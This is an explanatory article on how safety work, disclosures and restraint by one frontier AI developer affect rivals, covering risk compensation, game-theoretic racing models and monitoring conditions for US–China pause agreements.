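# Safety spillovers between competing AI developers: the role of verification and trust

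## What safety spillovers are and why they depend on trust

A safety spillover occurs when one artificial intelligence (AI) developer's safety work, disclosures or restraint makes a rival safer or less safe. The term applies above all to frontier developers, the companies and state programmes that build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. These developers compete for customers, staff and computing power, and governments compete too, chiefly those of the United States and China. But developers also share the risk of a disaster that would harm them all, whoever caused it.

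The term "spillover" comes from economics, where it describes knowledge reaching firms that did not pay for it. This usually hurts the firm that did pay. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025), a study of corporate science, treats spillovers to competitors as a risk of doing research, but adds that a firm can gain when outsiders build on its published work and it absorbs the results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the usual reasoning to AI, arguing that companies will probably do too little exploratory safety research because it costs a lot up front and much of the benefit goes to others.

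The common hazard complicates that reasoning, because a developer gains something when its competitor becomes safer. One contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, argued that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because the public and regulators would turn on the whole industry. Whether that shared interest outweighs the disadvantage of helping a competitor is hard to determine, and it depends on how the benefit passes from one developer to another.

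### Four channels

The simplest channel is a published safety method. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described constitutional AI, a way of training a model on an AI system's own judgements of its answers, guided by a written set of principles. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using this approach. A program can check answers to coding and mathematics problems but not to most open-ended questions, so DeepSeek had the model vote on the quality of answers and used the votes as feedback for training. A safety technique thus passed from an American company to a Chinese competitor without any agreement between them. DeepSeek did not have to trust Anthropic, because it could test the method on its own model.

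Warnings about incidents and dangers require more trust. The clearest precedent comes from nuclear power, where the industry created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes INPO as a private regulator that evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. Other plants can then learn from a fault at one of them. AI companies gave warnings of this kind when they disclosed incidents in 2026. A company that issues a warning admits a failure to its competitors, who may be unable to check the warning and may wonder whether the sender simply wants them to slow down.

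Safety practices can spread through common standards, when one developer binds itself to a rule and others adopt something similar. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model crossed a certain capability level, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and it credited its own policy with encouraging them. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, counts eleven other companies that have followed since 2023 (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

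That sequence is consistent with a spillover but doesn't prove one. Anthropic is judging the effect of its own policy, and the other companies may have had their own reasons. Adopting a framework also doesn't necessarily make a company safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found only limited evidence on how well common voluntary measures work over the long term. Spillovers can also weaken standards. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

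Restraint is the channel that depends most on trust. If a leading developer slows down, a competitor that fears losing its place has less reason to cut its testing short. In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as broadly able as a person) before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It also showed a small degree of restraint in 2019, when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages because of safety and security concerns and shared it with a few research partners during that process. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mentions this alongside the similar approach that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington took with their Grover models. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield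 all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, and they did not claim that one release caused the other.

So GPT-2 is an example of restraint, but only possibly of spillover. One reason to expect any spillover to be modest is that, in the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), rivals only partly match a single lab's slowdown.

### How a spillover can do harm

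Some safety findings also raise capability. One example is DeepSeek's successful use of constitutional AI. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* credits the method with both "notable alignment effects" and significantly better performance in subjective evaluations. The method improved a competitor's product and may have made it safer, but the report gives no separate figure for any gain in safety.

Safety and capability are hard to separate in general. A company that stopped its chatbots from inventing facts would make them safer and would also win customers from its competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats this as mostly good, since competition then gives companies a reason to do the safety work that customers notice. Work against rare catastrophes brings no such reward. If that is right, competitors will tend to be keenest to copy the safety findings that help sell the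 product, which are also the most likely to speed up the race. To address this problem, *Safetywashing* (2024) proposed that developers should claim to have improved safety only where they have made progress beyond what greater capability brings by itself.

The other harm comes from behaviour, and it can arise even if the finding adds nothing to capability. Suppose researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every company and government, yet some years later the systems on the market are exactly as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses this puzzle to introduce a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues. The discovery lowers the risk at any given level of performance. A company can keep that gain, or build a more powerful and riskier system than it would have dared before. Competition rewards the company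 that builds the more powerful system, and in the model this can wipe out the gain.

This is called risk compensation. Seat belts and bicycle helmets are familiar examples, and in most such cases the extra risk people take cancels only part of the safety benefit. How much of the benefit AI companies would cancel depends on where they start. A reckless company that already builds the most powerful system it can has no way to take more risk, so a safety discovery makes it safer. A fairly cautious company has been holding back, so it can respond to the discovery by building a more powerful system. Small safety discoveries may therefore do the least good among the developers who care most about safety. In Trager and his colleagues' model, total risk can even increase, though Modeling Cooperation considers the assumptions behind that result restrictive and the result unlikely in practice. The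 argument is theoretical and does not rest on an observed case from the AI industry.

### Why cautious companies may still race

Risk compensation assumes that companies feel pressure to go faster, but it is less obvious why they would if they all preferred to be careful. Racing here means developing capability as fast as possible regardless of the state of safety, and a race can happen even if every participant dislikes it.

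Askell and colleagues explain that testing, security work and research into misuse take time and money, and that a company gives up the most by doing them when the reward for arriving first is large. In their account, one company trims this work to move faster. This improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, so the others trim theirs too. Once they have all done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but they are building riskier systems. All of them would have been better off if none had trimmed the work. In the extreme case, they cut so much that winning is barely worthwhile.

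This is a collective action problem. All companies would gain if all cooperated, but each believes it does better by not cooperating, given what it expects of the others. Cooperating here means only maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, which companies can do while competing on everything else. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, is a more demanding form of cooperation that poses the same problem. States can face it too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a country may believe safety measures hold back its own AI industry, particularly if it thinks other countries are not adopting comparable ones.

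The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not, because a late entrant can learn from the leader's research and from the market's reaction, and some studies find that late entrants often do better. They also ask why drug companies, which care greatly about speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for safety failures. These pressures are weaker on AI companies because customers can rarely judge how safe a model is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. Competition therefore reduces safety only where being first is valuable and nobody else holds the developer responsible for safety failures.

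### Five factors that favour cooperation

Whether a given company holds firm depends on what it expects to gain and on what it believes about its competitor. Askell and colleagues put this in a short formula. Let p be the probability that one company assigns to the other's cooperating. This is what "trust" means in what follows: the probability one developer assigns to a rival's keeping its side of an arrangement. Let a be the value to the company of mutual cooperation, b the value of cooperating alone, c the value of defecting alone, and d the value of mutual defection. Cooperation is then the better choice when

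p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Five changes tip the balance towards cooperation. OpenAI illustrated several of them with cases from other industries.

- *High trust* means a higher p. A company can raise it by showing what it spends on safety, by committing itself in public, or by working with competitors on shared tests.
- *Shared upside* means a higher a, so that mutual caution is worth more to everyone.
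- *Low exposure* means that b is less painful. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, a careful manufacturer had little to fear from one that went on using lead, since the careless one could not sell there.
- *Low advantage* means a lower c. A company that departs from the standard for USB connectors gains nothing, because its product won't fit most devices.
- *Shared downside* means a lower d. Three Mile Island made plain to nuclear operators how badly they could all suffer from poor safety, and they paid for INPO.

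These factors affect one another. If a company has more to gain from cooperating, its competitor has more reason to expect it to cooperate, so trust rises with the incentives and can also fall with them. Askell and colleagues describe both upward and downward spirals. In a downward spiral, one side's visible loss of trust gives the other a reason to withdraw its own.

### A two-player illustration

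A made-up example illustrates the difference between incentives and trust. Two developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both restrain themselves and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

If its rival shows restraint, a developer gets a payoff of 5 from racing and 4 from restraint. If the rival races, those payoffs fall to 2 and 0. Racing is better in both cases (in game theory, it "dominates"), so both developers race and each gets 2, although each would have got 4 if both had shown restraint. More trust does not change this outcome, because a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint still prefers 5 to 4.

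Verification means checking evidence that a developer does what it says, rather than relying on its word alone. If a monitor catches a lone racer half the time, and being caught lowers the racer's payoff from 5 to 1, racing alone now brings 3 on average.

| One developer's choice | Payoff if the rival restrains | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, without verification | 5 | 2 |
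| Race, with verification | 3 | 2 |

Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, but racing is still the best reply to racing, so a developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. This probability, p, measures the developer's trust in its rival. Restraint brings 4p on average, and racing brings 3p + 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p is two-thirds, and above that restraint is the better choice. A developer that puts the chance at one-half will sensibly keep racing, with or without a monitor.

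Verification changes how much a developer gains by cheating, while trust is the developer's belief that others will hold back. Neither replaces the other. A better monitor lowers the trust required, and one that caught every lone racer would reduce the threshold from two-thirds to two-fifths. The threshold would not fall to zero, because a developer would still fear being the only one to hold back. If the monitor caught lone racers only a quarter of the time or less, restraint would be worse than racing for any developer less than certain that others would hold back.

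These results depend on who is penalized. In the example, a developer is penalized only if it races while the other restrains itself. This is roughly the situation when two rivals have only an agreement with each other, because once both have broken it, nobody is left to enforce it. If a government fined every racer it caught, whatever the other developer did, mutual racing would be worth 0 on average, and restraint would be the better choice for any developer that saw any chance of its rival doing the same. The developers would then need very little trust in each other, but they would need to believe that the government would impose the fines.

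Treating the problem as a single choice may also make it look harder than it is. Askell and colleagues think one-shot examples err on the side of pessimism, because rivals who meet repeatedly can reward good conduct and punish bad. They make an exception for very rapid AI progress, which might decide a race before anyone had time to respond. They also warn that real companies have more than two clear-cut options. A company can invest a little less in safety, or fail to foresee the effects of a cut, and the other side may be unable to tell whether it has broken the agreement. The 0.5 in the example obscures the need for someone to define what counts as racing and to recognise it.

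Several kinds of evidence bear on how safety spillovers work between real rivals. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, and their numbers are only as reliable as those assumptions. Gan describes the baseline figures in his model as a scenario, not as estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe. Controlled experiments can show how people respond when a rival cuts corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants reacted to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, but they were not running AI companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that such findings apply to real development only as far as the conditions match. The companies' own record shows how real developers act under real stakes, but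 it seldom reveals why. Technical studies can establish what a monitor is able to detect, but not whether a developer would allow the monitoring. Arms control treaties and industry safety bodies show that rivals have sometimes accepted checks on one another, though the technologies involved may have been easier to inspect than AI.

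## Mathematical models of racing and restraint

Economists model an AI race by specifying what each developer wants, what it can see and what it can do. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would change on its own. The result holds only for developers like those in the model, but it shows which assumptions lead to a race. Some fairly small changes to those assumptions lead to mutual restraint instead.

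### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

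How hard the teams race depends on how much they mind losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety Δ lower than the leader's. That isn't worth the extra risk if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams, so the leader chooses that level (or full safety, if Δ/e is more than 1). With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 0.8.

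Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model, and sharing the prize is one way to lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every company to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The winner then has less to gain over the losers. Suppose the companies pledge half the profits and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. In the paper's formula, this multiplies enmity by 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.625. If enmity was 1 before the pledge, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 would raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. The scheme still needs trust, because a company that won such a race might be powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to collect the donation. To get companies to join, Bova and colleagues suggest making the pledge binding only if all competitors sign it.

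The strangest result in the original model concerns what teams know about capability. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know no team's capability, not even their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2.

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
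| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a disaster can happen only if the winner, and therefore every team, is weak. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which can easily happen between two strong teams. Either case can be the more dangerous. With two teams, and µ and enmity both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with full information and 78% when each team knows only its own capability. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

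This result concerns information about capability, so it isn't necessarily bad news for verification. The teams in the model make no safety promises, so they can't learn whether a rival is keeping one. They also choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to reward or punish each other. Armstrong and colleagues themselves point out that secrecy can get in the way of trust and make agreements harder to reach.

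### More firms and more computing power

Adding teams raises the risk in most versions of that model, and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In theirs, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it does.

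The model also has a critical number of firms, below which firms expect a net gain from AGI after allowing for the danger. When there are more firms than this, they expect a net loss but still race. Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

Whether limiting computing power reduces risk also depends on this critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a crowded industry it also makes doom more likely, so a limit helps. When there are few firms, extra resources lower the risk because firms can use them for safety as well as speed, so a limit can backfire. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. However, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models the price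 of computing power, finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety unless those developers are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

Economists disagree about whether more competitors make things worse, and Polborn's own papers have reached both conclusions. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), he models players who choose how recklessly to pursue a prize. The danger arises only when there are at least two players, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. All the players settle on the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. If real races are like that, one careful company's restraint will do little while a reckless rival remains. In Polborn's model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, by contrast, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly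 leads its competitors to slow down too, which is a safety spillover in the strict sense.

### When rivals can respond

Real developers watch each other and adjust their behavior. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, so it rises more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed.

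Disaster can strike at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not while it is at or below it. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster arrives, depends on how far above the threshold that firm is, and never falls as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing alone doesn't make a firm that has overshot safe, because its existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up.

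Each firm's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits, and development costs them nothing.

Consider two firms that are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β, but they face the hazard, λ. If both pace, by advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at the slower rate g(α − β) and they face no hazard. Racing gains them (1 − g)(α − β) in growth and costs them λ. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

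λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The firms are therefore indifferent between racing and pacing at a hazard of 2% per unit of time, and both would be better off pacing at any higher hazard. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.

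That inequality compares two futures that the firms can reach only together, but the paper's main theorem gives two cutoffs that determine what each firm will actually do. The lower cutoff is also (1 − g)(α − β), because a firm can always abandon pacing and race for good, and it then earns at least the joint-racing payoff however its rival responds. Pacing therefore can't last if the joint-racing payoff is higher than the joint-pacing payoff.

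The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If the firm is slightly ahead, slowing to the safe speed avoids the hazard for a while but gives up (1 − g)α in growth. The hazard avoided exceeds the growth lost only if the hazard is above the cutoff. To calculate the cutoff, we need α itself as well as the difference α − β. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, the upper cutoff is 0.05.

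With those values there are three regions:

- *Effective hazard below 0.02.* Racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold cannot sustain pacing forever.
- *From 0.02 to 0.05.* Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- *Above 0.05.* Pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not, because a firm in the lead would slow down even against a rival that never did.

Trust matters most in the middle region. Both firms do better there if both pace (at exactly 0.02 they are indifferent), but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh analyze a case where a firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. The leader will therefore race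 if it expects no response, even though the difference is small.

In the middle region, a threat can sustain pacing without a court or regulator. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever after any breach. If the hazard can never exceed the upper cutoff, this works exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. The firms must also begin near the threshold, because a leader already far above it would race on rather than face a long and dangerous wait.

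Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because firms give up less by keeping to the speed of safety. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.01 and 0.025, and a constant hazard of 0.03 moves from the middle region into the one where universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough levels of risk, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

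The model favours cooperation by assuming that there are only two firms and that they share one safety threshold, so safety knowledge reaches both in full and at no cost. It makes cooperation harder by assuming that the firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society. *The Suicide Region* (2025) puts much more weight on this, arguing that the race can stop only if developers bear the cost of ruin, and derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace without such liability if the hazard to their own profits is high enough.

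### Hidden progress

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. AI companies often have internal models that are more advanced than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when profits and risk begin.

A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for the whole lag L before its rival notices. By the time the rival starts racing too, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps because the rival can only match its speed. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive.

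How much the lag matters depends on the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, firms can't sustain pacing at any lag, and at or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at every lag. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only up to a maximum lag. If we add a discount rate of 0.06 to the running example, the maximum is about 1.7 units of time at a hazard of 0.022, which is barely above the lower cutoff. It rises to about 9.1 units at a hazard of 0.03 and about 23 at 0.04. Firms that gain only a little from pacing therefore need to see each other's progress almost as it happens, while firms that fear disaster more can sustain pacing with much longer delays.

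Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-level access. This is close to the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' result, though both concern information about capability. Developers in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model use the information only once, to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model lets them use it to respond to cheating, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating.

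### How far a race departs from a common rule

Gan estimates how much competition speeds up AI developers. In his model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they each spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that sets the same capability research share for all three labs to maximize their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 6%.

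Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50% research share. He then adjusted how strongly the market rewards early arrival until 50% became each lab's best choice. The model can estimate how far a race of that kind departs from a common rule and what would have to be driving it, but it is not evidence that labs will race at that speed, because the 18 months is an input.

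Delay is valuable in the model because it gives safety knowledge time to build up. Gan asks how much another month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.25 percentage points, which offsets receiving the profits a month later. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Discounting again accounts for 0.25 of these, and another 0.50 comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality, because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest, since a lab that arrives earlier improves its chance of winning the prize at the others' expense.

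The share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to the contest depends on which cause he removes first. If he removes the contest first, 91% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule disappears. If he removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average is 65%, and it drops to 44% if the assumed probability of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25%. If that probability is below about 12%, labs do not choose the 50% research share, however strong the contest is. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, although he argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

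| Arrangement in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab adopts the common-rule share alone | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | 57% |
| All labs spend 25% on safety, with speed left free | 75% | 54% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 6% |

If one lab almost stops its capability research, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring. If one lab slows only slightly, its rivals slow too when the prize for leadership is large compared with what a lab is worth without it, but they speed up when the prize is smaller. Gan's baseline is exactly at the point where the response switches. So the response in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where a credible commitment to caution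 slows everyone, isn't guaranteed.

Full publication of capability findings has a much larger effect. If every lab immediately published all its findings, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry's frontier, so each would take account of all the danger it added. In the model, the labs then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan presents this as an ideal that real releases fall short of. Labs can gain a head start by publishing late, they keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish.

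Gan applies the model to the voluntary accord on safety controls and audits that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits can make labs do more safety work, but when Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs also put more into capability, and the risk falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4%. These figures assume that the labs do the extra safety work. The model doesn't cover whether audits would make them do it, or how well auditors do their job.

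### What a transfer of safety knowledge is worth

Gan's equation for danger can also be used to estimate roughly how large a safety spillover is. A lab's hazard is the danger from its capability and speed, multiplied by e^(−S), where S is its stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the baseline rate adds about 1.03 to S, so it multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.

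Gan does not model safety findings passing between racing labs, but this is easy to add. Suppose two labs each create a hazard of 1% a month, and one does an extra year of safety research. If half of the knowledge transfers, the rival's S rises by about 0.515. This multiplies its hazard by e^(−0.515), or about 0.60.

| Monthly hazard | First lab | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 1.00% | 1.00% | 2.00% |
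| After it, with no transfer | 0.36% | 1.00% | 1.36% |
| After it, with half transferred | 0.36% | 0.60% | 0.96% |
| After it, with all transferred | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.72% |

Even a partial transfer is worth having, because half of the knowledge gives the rival more than half of the benefit (0.40 of a possible 0.64 points). In this equation, each further piece of knowledge removes a fixed proportion of the remaining hazard, so later pieces reduce it by less. A developer might want to help its competitor because, with no transfer, nearly three-quarters of the danger that the first lab still faces in this example comes from the other lab.

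The starting hazards are invented and Gan's 0.36 comes from a scenario he assumed, so only the pattern means much. That pattern depends on the knowledge working on a rival's models, being new to the rival, and not changing what the rival builds.

### When safer methods invite more risk

Developers may respond to a safety discovery by pursuing more performance instead of more safety, which is known as risk compensation. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this in a 2022 working paper, using a curve that shows the best performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A safety discovery raises the curve, and each developer then picks a new point on it, up to what Modeling Cooperation calls a "performance boundary", beyond which further performance gains cost too much. A series of small discoveries may not improve overall safety until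 the developers reach that boundary.

Total risk rises only in the unlikely case that a discovery works equally well at all levels of performance and the model uses a particular formula for deciding who wins. Modeling Cooperation also notes that the model leaves out the possibility that a discovery encourages researchers to push the boundary itself outwards, which would lead even developers already at the boundary to take some extra risk.

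In other models, the offset is only partial. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of an online series on modelling AI governance, describes developers that spend money on safety and performance separately. A disaster at any developer ruins all of them. Otherwise, each developer's share of the prize equals its share of total performance. When safety gets cheaper, developers also spend more on performance, but this offsets only part of the safety gain. Cheaper performance does not improve safety, because a developer that spent the savings on safety would share the benefit with its rival and fall behind. In a variant where better systems are harder to make safe, raising the price of inputs such as computing power improves safety if the cost of safety grows faster than the cost of performance, and reduces it if the cost of safety grows more slowly.

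The labs in Gan's model also partly compensate. When their safety research becomes more productive, they race faster, which offsets between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. As a rough guide, if the rival in the transfer example offset 30% of its 0.40-point gain, its hazard would be 0.72% a month and the total would be 1.08%, still well below the 1.36% without any transfer. The rival would have to take on about two-thirds more underlying danger than before to cancel the spillover completely.

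Whether a real rival would do that depends first on how much it is holding back. Compensation requires what a commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, calls "meaningful restraint", and the commenter doubts that developers are restraining themselves much for safety. If that is right, compensation is a minor problem for now but will become a bigger one if pacing succeeds.

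A binding rule on speed largely solves this problem, but a rule that is reset whenever safety improves solves only part of it. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes 25% more productive, the best common rule lets the labs spend 0.22% of their computing power on capability research instead of 0.06%. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 5.8% to 4.9%.

The effect of safety research also depends on what it changes. By Fudenberg and Koh's theorem, research that makes the safety threshold rise faster favours pacing, while research that only makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold favours racing. In the earlier example, with g at 0.5 and a hazard of 0.03, firms can sustain pacing and face no danger. If a discovery halves the hazard to 0.015, it falls below the lower cutoff of 0.02 and pacing collapses. The firms then race and expose themselves to the remaining hazard.

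How much a developer can gain by taking extra risk also matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams keep more of their safety when µ is high, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little. In Gan's model, labs slow down when arriving first counts for less. Halving the strength of the contest reduces their capability research from 50% of their computing power to 8%. In a market like that, a rival has less reason to use a borrowed safety method to go faster.

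## Mathematical models of monitoring and warnings

Rivals can keep up a pause only if each expects to learn of the others' secret capability development early enough to respond. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing becomes harder to sustain the longer progress stays hidden. Monitoring also costs money, and no country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out when monitoring can meet both conditions. The paper provides a test for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. It uses the model of AI progress from Gan's work on competing labs, but the players are two countries.

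### How a follower catches up

One country leads, and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month, so, unlike the follower's own research, it slows as the gap narrows.

If the leader halts, the follower therefore needs more than six months to draw level. Let G be the gap when the leader halts, a the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If a is constant, the follower catches up after

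(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

The ratio δG/a compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. When diffusion is about four times as large, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up, diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress for it to close its six-month lag in 12 months. Both durations are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% is calculated from them rather than measured.

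A leader can thus pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. A joint pause has no such limit because the gap stays fixed. Gan puts the probability of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader takes its 12-month pause alone, and 7% if both pause for 24 months. But these figures assume that the first country to finish the race also ends the danger from the other's AI, for example by intervening against it. If both countries' programmes run to completion, the probability is 79% even with the 24-month joint pause.

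### Deterrence at an acceptable price

Both countries gain from a joint pause, but each would gain more by secretly breaking it. In Gan's example, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6, so without monitoring both race.

The response window is the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. For the leader, this is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If inspectors find the secret programme within the window, the leader restarts, and both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because the leader would get only 0.6 by waiting. If inspectors find the programme too late, the cheating country keeps its payoff of 3.2.

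Let m be the average number of findings that inspectors would make each month while a secret programme is running. Over a window of w months, they find it with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which means that m must be at least 0.383/w. Gan calls this the deterrence bound. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, which gives inspectors a 32% chance of finding the programme in time. A cheat then expects 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5, exactly what it would get by complying.

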